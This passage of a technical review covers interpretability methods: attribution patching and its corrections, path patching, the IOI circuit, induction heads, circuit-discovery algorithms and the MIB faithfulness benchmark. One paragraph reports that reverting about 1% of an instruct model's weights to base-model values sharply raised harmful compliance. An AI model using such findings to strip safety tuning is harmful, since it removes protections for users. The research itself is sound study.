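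This comparison is weaker than it looks. By the chain rule, the activation function contributes f″(z) multiplied by the slope of the score in the neuron's output, and the comparison leaves out that factor. Other results in the paper suggest that the local nonlinearity matters a great deal for neurons. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% when applied to a neuron's value before the activation function, and 4.3% when applied to the value after it. The true effect of the patch is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the neuron's own nonlinearity. Using the later value, as Kramár and colleagues do, removes most of the error without extra computation. For an attention head's output, by contrast, all the nonlinearity comes later in the network.

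The median head had an error of 4% to 7%, which the correction reduced to about 1%. Errors were much larger for the heads with the largest true effects. The table shows the average error for the top five of these heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects across heads.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, one head at a time |
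|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

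The results depend more on the task than on model size. In Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step correction removed 82% of the error on IOI but only 8% on factual recall. On Pythia-410M, the patches were too large for a single step, which more than doubled the error.

Curvature probably doesn't explain the error that remains on factual recall. Integrated gradients for one head should approach the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows, and so should the multi-step correction, but on Gemma-2-2B the error of both stopped falling near 40%. Extra steps did not help integrated gradients on Pythia-410M either, where its error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Zhang and Wang report that their five-step correction beat 35-step integrated gradients with less than a third of the computation, but 10-step integrated gradients had a lower error than both.

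In GPT-2 small, for example, one head that detects repeated names in the IOI task has the seventh-largest true effect, 0.77. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.17 and ranked it 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

### Flagging unreliable estimates, and the cost at 8 billion parameters

To decide which estimates to trust, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order one:

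reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |δ · ∇M(a)|).

A score near zero means that the correction would hardly change the estimate, and a score near 1 means that the correction could cancel or double the estimate. The head in GPT-2 small scored 1.32. On Pythia-410M, flagging scores above 0.3 identified 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

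Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only the flagged heads, and report that on IOI in GPT-2 small this achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. However, the score contains the same Hessian term as the one-step correction, so anyone who has computed the score already has the correction. Flagging can save computation only when the next step is more computationally intensive, such as the multi-step correction or a real patch.

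Integrated gradients is estimated to take about 25 GPU-days per task at 8 billion parameters when it moves one head at a time. With 10 steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, this version needs 10,240 backward passes per prompt. EAP-IG moves everything together, so with the same number of steps it needs only 10 passes per prompt, regardless of the number of heads, but it measures a different quantity. The one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models.

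Zhang and Wang count 10 backward passes per head for both a five-step correction and 10-step integrated gradients, yet they could run only the correction on Llama-3.1-8B. In an appendix, they attribute this difference to computing Hδ for all the heads together. But this product also includes the mixed derivatives between heads, which the correction for a single head should leave out. In the OR and AND gates, neither unit has any curvature of its own, so the correction should be zero. The mixed derivatives are −1 for OR and +1 for AND, and the shared product would move each unit's score to ½ in both gates. That is the Shapley value, but it is wrong for a method meant to estimate single ablations. Zhang and Wang don't report how large these mixed terms are in real models. They also tested no model above 9 billion parameters, and most of their experiments changed only one token of the prompt.

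### Correcting estimates with a few real patches

A simpler way to find the errors is to patch some of the units and compare the results with the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that on a given prompt the errors of many units have the same sign. Their method patches a small representative sample of units, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimate for every unit it has not patched. It uses its remaining patches on the units with the largest estimates.

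With 256 patches per layer, this reduced the average error for MLP neurons by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with spending the same computing time on patching only the units with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, 256 patches cover about 1% of a layer's neurons. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the units with the largest estimates, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

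Errors can also recur across prompts, so measurements on a few prompts can correct the estimate of a head's average effect over a whole task. On factual recall, this correction reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, without any patches on the new prompts. On IOI, it increased the error by 52% in one of the two models. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they had measured the errors mainly on prompts where the head's estimated effect was large.

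## How components in different layers build on one another

Ablation and gradients each give a component one score for its effect on the output, regardless of the route that effect takes. A transformer has many such routes because a component can read what any earlier component added to the residual stream, even many layers before.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) expresses the connection between components in different layers as a product of weights. A component reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by an input matrix, and writes to it by multiplying its result by an output matrix. If layer normalisation is ignored, multiplying the later component's input matrix by the earlier one's output matrix gives the "virtual weights" between them. If this product is zero, the later component can't read anything directly from the earlier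 one. Elhage and colleagues also found that some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, and took this as a hint that these neurons cancel information in the stream.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

An ablation measures a unit's total effect, which is the change in the output score when we replace the unit's activation and recompute every later layer. The unit's direct effect reaches the unembedding through the residual stream alone, while its indirect effect passes through later components.

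Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, separate these effects by writing out a network in full. If two layers f₀ and f₁ each add their output to their input, the network computes

G(x) = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x)).

The input x appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Suppose f₀(x) = x, f₁(z) = z², the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. The output is 1 + 1 + 2² = 6. Removing f₀ only from the middle term lowers the output by 1, its direct effect. Removing it only inside f₁ lowers the output by 3, its indirect effect. Removing it from both places lowers the output by 4.

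Each added attention or MLP block doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 24 of these blocks, so it has about 17 million paths even if we count each attention block as a single component.

Direct logit attribution estimates every component's direct effect from one ordinary run of the model. It splits a logit into one term per component, holding the layer normalisation divisor at its value from that run. For the IOI task, a head's score is its term for Mary minus its term for John. A component that supplies information only to later heads gets no credit, even if the model can't do the task without it.

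### Query, key and value composition

An earlier attention head can affect a later one through the later head's query, keys or values. The later head computes a query at the position it writes to, and a key and a value at each position it can attend to. The query and keys determine the attention weights, and the head copies a weighted sum of the values.

Elhage and colleagues summarise each head with two matrices. The attention score from position i to position j is xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where x is the residual stream at a position. If the head attends only to position j, it writes W_OV xⱼ. An earlier head h₁ can then affect a later head h₂ through any of these products:

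| Composition | What h₁ helps to determine | Product of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query | what h₂ looks for | W_QK(h₂)ᵀ W_OV(h₁) |
| Key | which positions match | W_QK(h₂) W_OV(h₁) |
| Value | what h₂ copies | W_OV(h₂) W_OV(h₁) |

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" measures the strength of a connection by dividing the size of the two matrices' product by the size of each matrix. The calculation needs no prompts, so it shows what a head can read but not how much it uses on a given sentence. It is also easy to get wrong. The paper's original figure for a two-layer model showed significant composition with only one first-layer head because a bug in the code hid other connections. The corrected figure shows that two of the later heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

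In value composition, an attention head moves information that a head in an earlier layer has already moved, so the pair acts like an additional "virtual" head. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers that could combine this way. Removing all these virtual heads from the two-layer model had only a small effect on its performance, but Elhage and colleagues suspect they matter more in larger models.

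### Induction heads

Key composition makes it possible to continue a repeated sequence. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", which GPT-2 confidently continues with "athan". The name consists of two tokens, "N" and "athan", so the prompt has the form A B … A and the answer is B. In the simplest version, two heads produce it:

1. At "athan", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds the information that the preceding token was "N".
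2. At the second "N", a head in a later layer has a query that matches positions preceded by "N". The key at "athan" now contains that information, so the head attends there.
3. The later head, called an induction head, copies the identity of "athan" to the last position, which raises the logit of "athan".

Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads also continue repeated sequences of random tokens, which ordinary word statistics don't help predict. A single layer couldn't carry out this procedure, because the key at "athan" would contain no information about the token before it.

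Suppose the two heads add 4 to the logit of "athan" together, and neither does anything else.

| Score | Previous-token head | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0 | 4 |
| Indirect effect | 4 | 0 |
| Total effect (single ablation) | 4 | 4 |

Ablating either head removes the whole contribution, as in an AND gate. The two ablation scores are therefore equal, but they would also be equal if both heads fed a third component that needed both of them, so they don't show that one head reads the other's output. Neither does the Shapley value, which is 2 for each head. Comparing the direct and total effects shows that the previous-token head works through a later component, but not which one.

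The induction head's attention weights are just as incomplete. They show that the head copied from "athan", but not that it depended on another head to find that position.

Real induction heads are more complicated than this three-step account. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLPs. They fed unrelated text into every path that the account treats as unimportant, and measured the absolute change in the loss on each token. Feeding unrelated text into all paths through the two induction heads gave an average change of 0.702, which they took as 0% explained. The three-step account left an average change of about 0.50, so it explained 28.2%.

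Many of the missing paths ran through first-layer heads that attend to the current token and write its identity to the stream again. Including these paths raised the explained share to 48.6%, with most of the gain in the queries and values. For the keys alone, the share rose only from about 53% to 56%, which suggests that the keys also contain information from further back than the previous token. The measure is strict because it penalises decreases in the loss as much as increases, but it still shows that the standard account leaves out much of what these heads do.

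### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the connection between a sender and a receiver. On the IOI task, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the IOI prompt and on a matching prompt with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with the sender's output taken from the other prompt and all other heads held at their original outputs. Record the query, key or value that the receiver would compute.
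3. Run the IOI prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's query, key or value with the recorded one, and let everything after it respond. The fall in the logit difference is the effect of the connection.

Step 2 holds the other heads fixed, which blocks any route through them. The MLPs can still change, so this method, unlike direct logit attribution, counts a route that passes only through MLPs as direct. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits, including any effect through MLPs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths by giving each path its own copy of the input, as in the formula for G.

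### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They found the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those heads' inputs, and so on, identifying a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Class | Heads | Position | Attends to | Contribution |
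|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | marks "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signals the repetition and where the name first occurred |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | signals the same as the duplicate-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
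| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | final "to" | varies | replaces missing name movers |

All three kinds of composition occur in this circuit. The previous-token heads affect the keys of the induction heads, the induction and duplicate-token heads affect the values of the S-inhibition heads, and the S-inhibition heads affect the queries of the name movers. Direct logit attribution would pick out the name movers and their negative counterparts but give little credit to the 13 heads in the first four rows.

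The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers either by the name "John" or by its position. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts, in which the name, the position or both were different. The resulting logit difference was approximately

2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much.

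The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering this signal in their outputs caused at least 88% of the drop caused by altering it in the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name caused less than 8%. This is an unusual use of induction heads, which would copy the next token, "went", on ordinary repeated text. A head's contribution therefore depends on which later components read its output and what information they use from it.

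Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. Since the model uses repetition to identify the wrong name, repeating the correct name, "Mary", should lead to errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above "Mary" on 23% of prompts, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated the subject's name instead. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit.

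The circuit doesn't explain what the MLPs do. Removing any one MLP after the first left performance good, but the model could no longer do the task when all of them were removed. This would be easy to miss if MLPs were ablated only one at a time.

### Routes that change during training

Two networks can rely on similar components but connect them differently. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found this in successive training checkpoints of one model, Pythia-1b, by studying how it chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet".

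One study swapped a neuron's activation and measured the effect twice, once normally and once with a later attention head's value input held fixed. Any effect that disappeared in the second measurement must have passed through that head. Early in training, information about whether the subject was singular or plural travelled mainly through two heads in layer 15. By step 18,000 of 143,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important.

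The neurons at the subject changed much less. Eighteen of the 21 most important ones at step 18,000 were still among the most important at the end. The model was already 99.0% accurate by step 2,000 and finished at 94.8%, so neither its behaviour nor a list of important neurons would have revealed the new route.

In the final model, Yao and colleagues reduced the main route to the layer 13 head, ten neurons before it, and eight neurons after it. When they replaced these components' activations with those from the sentence with the other subject, such as "key" instead of "keys", they got 83% of the effect of changing the subject itself. They selected some of the neurons by hand and don't claim the circuit is complete, since one of the layer 15 heads still carries a weaker signal.

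### Why the effects of paths don't add up

In the example with f₁(z) = z², removing one path at a time lowers the output by 1, 1, 3 and 3. These losses add up to 8, although the output is 6. The excess comes from the two paths that meet inside the square. Paths in a transformer meet in a similar way inside MLPs, layer normalisation and attention.

The layer normalisation divisor is the standard deviation of the residual stream, so removing a component can change the divisor, as happens in self-repair. Suppose the score before division is 20 and the divisor is 10, so the output is 2. A component that supplies 4 of the 20 gets 4/10 = 0.4 from direct logit attribution. If removing it also reduces the divisor to 9, the output becomes 16/9 ≈ 1.78, and the true direct effect is 2 − 1.78 = 0.22.

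Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how far direct logit attribution differs from the true direct effect for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sequences of text. The difference was 49% of the average effect size. They then replaced the divisor in each normalisation layer with a constant, one layer at a time, fine-tuning the model as they went. This reduced the error to zero, because the last step was then linear, and raised the model's loss by less than 0.1.

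The 49% may overstate the problem for the IOI task. Baroni and colleagues scored the logit of a single token, which can be far from zero for reasons that don't affect the probabilities. The error from a changed divisor is proportional to the score that remains after the removal, so it should usually be smaller for a logit difference.

The normalisation divisor also links otherwise unconnected components. A head that writes in a direction no later head reads still changes the divisor, which rescales the input of almost every later component. However, removing normalisation did not significantly improve attribution patching, so most of that method's error probably has other causes.

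An attention score is the product of a query and a key. If one earlier head contributes to the query and another to the key, part of the score exists only because both are present, and there is no obviously right way to divide it between them. The softmax also makes each position's weight depend on the scores of all the others. Elhage and colleagues avoid both problems by saving the attention weights from one run and holding them fixed in a second. In a model without MLPs, and leaving normalisation aside, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens, so the effects of the remaining paths add up exactly. But fixing the weights removes all query and key composition, so the previous-token head in the "Nathan" example would receive an attribution of zero. Some later methods instead attribute attention scores to pairs of learned features.

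### The Hidden Heroes study

If early components affect the output mainly through later ones, an attribution method might misjudge components according to their depth. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, looked for this pattern in transformers with four layers of four heads each. The models learned to reverse or sort sequences of three to seven integers, and Ye tested them on sequences of eight to eleven.

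Each model had 20 components, including the MLPs. Ye ranked them by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, and again by how much mean-ablating each one reduced accuracy. The rank correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across ten training runs. On sorting, most of the heads that ranked much higher by gradient than by ablation, which Ye calls "Gradient Bloats", were in the second layer. Most of the "Hidden Heroes", which ranked much lower by gradient, were in the last layer.

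Removing one Bloat at a time from the sorting models reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, while removing all of a model's Bloats together reduced it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that individual results predict, but that figure compares the loss from removing several components with the average loss from removing one. The ten models had 35 Bloats among their attention heads, or 3.5 per model, so the individual losses would add up to about 11 points. The joint loss is about four times that, which is still strong evidence of redundancy. The effect varied widely between models. In one, single removals had almost no effect and joint removal reduced accuracy from 73% to zero, while in another the drops were 9 and 14 points respectively.

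This redundancy weakens the study's main conclusion, that gradients overrate the early components. The rank correlations use single ablation as the ground truth, but the joint test shows that single ablation underrates these components as a group. On sorting, removing the two most extreme Bloats did 25.4 points of damage, compared with 13.9 for the two most extreme Heroes. On reversal, removing the Heroes did more damage, 36.4 points compared with 10.1 for the Bloats.

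The results also provide little evidence about attribution patching, because Ye used the gradient of the weights rather than of the activations. The weight gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to further training of a component. On the sorting task, the average gradient was more than three times as large in the second layer as in the last, so depth alone could account for much of the ranking.

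Ye argues that simple tasks should be the easiest case for gradients and expects them to do worse on larger models, but did not test any pretrained language model. Attribution patching did well in Kramár and colleagues' tests on much larger models, so the low correlation on sorting probably doesn't apply to that method. The redundancy is more likely to generalise, since GPT-2 small's name movers and their backups show a milder form of it.

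## Finding circuits and testing them

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, tracing connections back from the logits. Automated methods instead treat the whole model as a graph and select part of it. The nodes are the attention heads, the MLP blocks, the input and the output, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can receive its output. The graph for GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. To test a candidate circuit, researchers run the model with ordinary activations on the circuit's edges and replacement activations on all the others.

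Testing every possible circuit is infeasible, so methods for finding circuits remove edges one at a time, rank all the edges by a score, or use gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, starts from the full graph and prunes it:

1. Start at the output and work back through the components towards the input.
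2. For each edge into the current component, replace the activation it carries with the one from a corrupted prompt. Edges removed earlier stay replaced.
3. Measure how much further this moves the output from that of the full model.
4. If the increase is below a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

The usual distance is the KL divergence, which is the sum of p log(p/q) over the vocabulary, where p is a token's probability in the full model and q its probability in the pruned one. It is zero if the two distributions agree. If C is the current circuit, ACDC removes edge e when

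KL(full ‖ C without e) − KL(full ‖ C) < τ.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule without the second term. The threshold must still apply to the increase in divergence, because the finished circuits have divergences of 0.24 to 0.50 at thresholds below 0.002. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuit for a copying task kept 2.6% of 80,581 edges. Moving to the next threshold tested, about 2.5 times higher or lower, changed a circuit's size by a factor of two to three. The full extraction pipeline took about 736 GPU-hours for 75 circuits in five models.

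ACDC can detect redundancy because removed edges stay removed. In the OR gate, it removes the first unit it tests, finds that the output now depends on the second, and keeps that one. In the AND gate, it keeps both. It therefore finds a sufficient set, but the order of testing determines which of two interchangeable units it keeps.

This also happens in real models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 small several times, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them and 608 appeared in at least one. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges and shared only 302.

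### Ranking edges and cutting the list

Edge attribution patching (EAP) and its extension EAP-IG estimate every edge's effect from gradients. To build a circuit, researchers average each edge's estimate over many prompts, keep the top k edges, and discard any that no longer connect to the rest. They often choose the smallest k for which the circuit recovers a set share of the model's behaviour, such as 80%.

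This is much faster than ACDC and gives circuits of every size from one set of scores. Researchers must also choose whether to rank edges by signed score or by absolute value. Ranking by signed score selects only edges that help the model give the right answer, while ranking by absolute value also selects edges that push the model away from that answer, such as those from GPT-2 small's negative name movers.

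The weakness of a ranking is that it doesn't account for what else is in the circuit. Plain EAP, for example, gives both units of an OR gate a score of zero and may drop them both. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that the top k edges may not form connected paths. In their models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy on the copying task, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

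### Learning a mask

A mask gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its ordinary activation to keep, with the replacement activation making up the rest. Training adjusts all the numbers together to preserve the model's behaviour, while a penalty on the total pushes most of them towards zero. The model's weights stay fixed.

Edge Pruning, a widely used version from 2024, adds random noise during training to push masks to exactly 0 or 1. It also automatically adjusts the penalty's strength to reach a target circuit size. In an OR gate, this kind of training keeps one unit and drops the other, and which one it keeps depends on the random start.

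Mask learning accounts for joint effects, but its penalty needs careful tuning, and each circuit size requires a separate training run. It can also use a lot of memory.

### Matryoshka Attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, avoid the penalty by training on all circuit sizes at once. The method gives each of N units a score s, initially zero, and repeats these steps:

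1. Draw a budget k at random from 1 to N − 1.
2. Draw a clean prompt and its corrupted counterpart.
3. Compute a mask for each unit, αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The constant c is the same for all units, and a numerical search finds the value that makes the masks add up to k.
4. Run the model on the clean prompt. Replace each unit's output with αᵢ times the output it computes in this run plus (1 − αᵢ) times its output on the corrupted prompt.
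5. Compute the loss, such as the negative of the logit difference, and use its gradient to update the scores.

For example, suppose three units have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, c is about −1.11 and the masks are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, c is about 1.11 and the masks are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises every mask but never changes their order. One training run therefore ranks the units, and each circuit taken from that ranking contains all the smaller ones. For testing, the top k units stay fully intact and the rest are fully replaced.

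Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss in unit i's mask. The gradient for the unit's score is

∂loss/∂sᵢ = αᵢ(1 − αᵢ)(gᵢ − ḡ),

where ḡ is the average slope over all units, weighted by α(1 − α). The factor αᵢ(1 − αᵢ) is largest when the mask is ½, so training mainly reorders units near the cutoff. A unit rises only if restoring it helps more than restoring the average unit.

At the first step all the scores are zero, so every mask equals t = k/N. This is the diagonal path from the gates, along which all units return together. Averaged over k, the first update with plain gradient descent is proportional to

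∫ 6t(1 − t) gᵢ(t) dt, from t = 0 to 1,

minus the average of this integral over all units. Apart from its sign, this is integrated gradients with more weight on the middle of the path. With the Adam optimiser, which most of the experiments used, the result can differ because Adam rescales each unit's gradient. When its stabilising constant is very small, only the sign of the gradient matters.

After the first step the masks differ, and units get credit for what they add to the currently favoured ones. With two units the budget is always 1. In an AND gate, a unit with a slightly lower score becomes more useful and catches up. In an OR gate, it becomes less useful and falls further behind, so two interchangeable units can end up with very different scores, which breaks the symmetry axiom. The scores give an order for adding units to a circuit, and do not divide up the credit for the output.

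The scores also don't add up to the change in the output, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the masks. Arora and colleagues point out that Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem therefore doesn't cover the method. This doesn't establish how well the scores predict the model's local behaviour.

### Faithfulness and the MIB benchmark

Comparing these methods requires a common measure of how well a circuit reproduces the full model. Mueller and colleagues use

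faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(full) − m(empty)],

where m is usually the logit difference and the empty circuit has everything replaced. If m is 3.5 for the full model, −3.5 for the empty circuit and 2.8 for the candidate, the faithfulness is 6.3/7 = 0.9. It can exceed 1. Dropping the negative name movers from GPT-2 small, for example, can make the model prefer Mary more strongly than it normally does.

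A circuit can exaggerate the model's preference. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on the purpose, so the benchmark MIB has two metrics. Both are computed from a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, measured at ten sizes from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. Exaggeration therefore improves CPR but worsens CMD.

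The benchmark covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Besides IOI, the tasks are adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The circuit results include only pairs of model and task where the model performs reasonably well. This table shows some of the 2025 CMD scores, where lower is better.

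| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Gemma, IOI | Llama, IOI | Llama, ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
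| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run | not run | not run |

EAP-IG did best on average across both metrics. Selecting whole components worked poorly because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing edges, which quickly uses up the size limit. The learned mask needed too much memory for the larger models.

Patching edges one at a time measures each edge's exact effect, but on Qwen it produced much worse circuits than the gradient estimates did. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for this slow method, which may explain part of the gap. They also note that these individual effects may not predict what happens when many edges change together. EAP-IG changes the whole input gradually, so it may capture some of those joint effects.

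A model trained to contain a known IOI circuit allowed a more direct check, which scored each method by the probability that it ranks a true edge above a false one. A variant of EAP-IG that interpolates activations scored 0.81, while exact patching scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 of random rankings.

A competition later in 2025, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), drew eight circuit methods from three teams and brought modest improvements. One team averaged the scores of three gradient methods and a learned mask, which raised the CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Another team repeatedly resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose scores changed sign. This raised Llama's CPR on IOI from 2.08 to 2.39, but the method's CMD on multiple-choice questions was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. The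 third team scored entire paths from input to output, which gave a CMD of 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen.

### What a CPR of 5.6 means

Arora and colleagues report a much larger improvement. When they wrote their paper, Matryoshka Attribution with edges as units ranked first on MIB's leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

Circuits that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits' preference for the right answer, measured from the empty circuit, was on average 5.6 times as strong as the model's own. CMD is the average distance from 1, so the same circuits would have a CMD of at least 4.6, far worse than a random ranking. The training maximised the logit difference, and a larger logit difference gives a higher CPR. The high score shows that the method is very good at finding edges that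 favour the right answer, but not that its circuits behave like the model.

Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can offset poor faithfulness at others. The metric also gives large circuits most of the weight, with half of the area coming from circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges and only about a tenth from circuits with less than 10%. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness has to reach 1 once the circuit includes every edge.

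Compactness, an additional metric, is the share of prompts where the circuit prefers the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. By this measure, Matryoshka Attribution was ahead of integrated gradients for some types of unit and close behind for others, so its advantage is much smaller than the CPR scores suggest.

In tests that treated whole components as units, Matryoshka Attribution had a higher CPR than ten-step integrated gradients on all 12 combinations of model and task, by an average of 0.77. A version without learning scored 0.74 lower than the trained version, which shows how much the training contributes. The untrained version did about as well as a variant of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path, as the derivation of the first step predicts. Ranking components by the effect of restoring them one at a time was no better on average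 than ranking them randomly.

The masks learned in a separate training run for each size came closer, 0.21 behind, but took about 50 times as much compute. Neither method required the smaller circuits to lie inside the larger ones, but on average 97% of the smaller circuits' components were also in the larger ones with one method, and 90% with the other. Requiring circuits to be nested therefore seems to make them only slightly worse, at least for whole components.

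Arora and colleagues also applied the method to weights, using a reward for complying with harmful requests as the training signal. Each unit was a row of a weight matrix, which could take its values from either Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or its base model. Restoring the highest-scoring 1% of weights to their base-model values raised a score for harmful compliance from 2.6 to 84.0, while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. This test measured the behaviour of a complete model, so the result doesn't depend on CPR or on replacing most of the network's activations.

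### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

A faithfulness score describes how a circuit behaves when the activations in the rest of the network are replaced. Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that these scores are sensitive to the type of ablation, and that a good average can hide failures on individual prompts.

Geng and colleagues measured how often this leads to the wrong choice between two circuits. They started with published circuits for four tasks and made variants of equal size by swapping some components for others. They scored each variant on 100 prompts by how close its output distribution was to the full model's, and measured how often it gave the right answer on another 100. Both measurements used activations from other prompts as replacements. In the Greater-Than task, which is to complete a range of years, any year later than the first counted as right. In IOI and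 the other two tasks, completing Python documentation and acronyms, the right answer was the full model's answer. The table shows how often the circuit with the closer distribution gave fewer right answers.

| Task | Other prompts' activations | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
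| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, zero ablation was no better than a coin flip at identifying the more accurate circuit in a pair. When it was wrong, the circuit it ranked higher was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate than the other.

The comparison favours the first column because the answers checked came from the type of ablation used in that column. Errors in that column were also smaller, with average losses of 1.2 to 4.0 points. But errors were more frequent for circuits found by search methods, including ACDC and EAP-IG. Even with activations from other prompts, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

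Geng and colleagues blame the altered activations around the circuit. When they restored some of the full model's signals, 96 of 100 wrong rankings reversed. This supports their explanation, but it doesn't show how often the explanation holds, because they had selected these 100 cases.

Faithfulness can also be extreme on an individual prompt simply because corrupting the prompt barely changes the full model's score. If the full model's score changes by only 0.1 and the circuit's changes by 0.4, the circuit's faithfulness is 4. Wu and colleagues found that the worst values tended to occur on such prompts, and argue that most of this variation is harmless.

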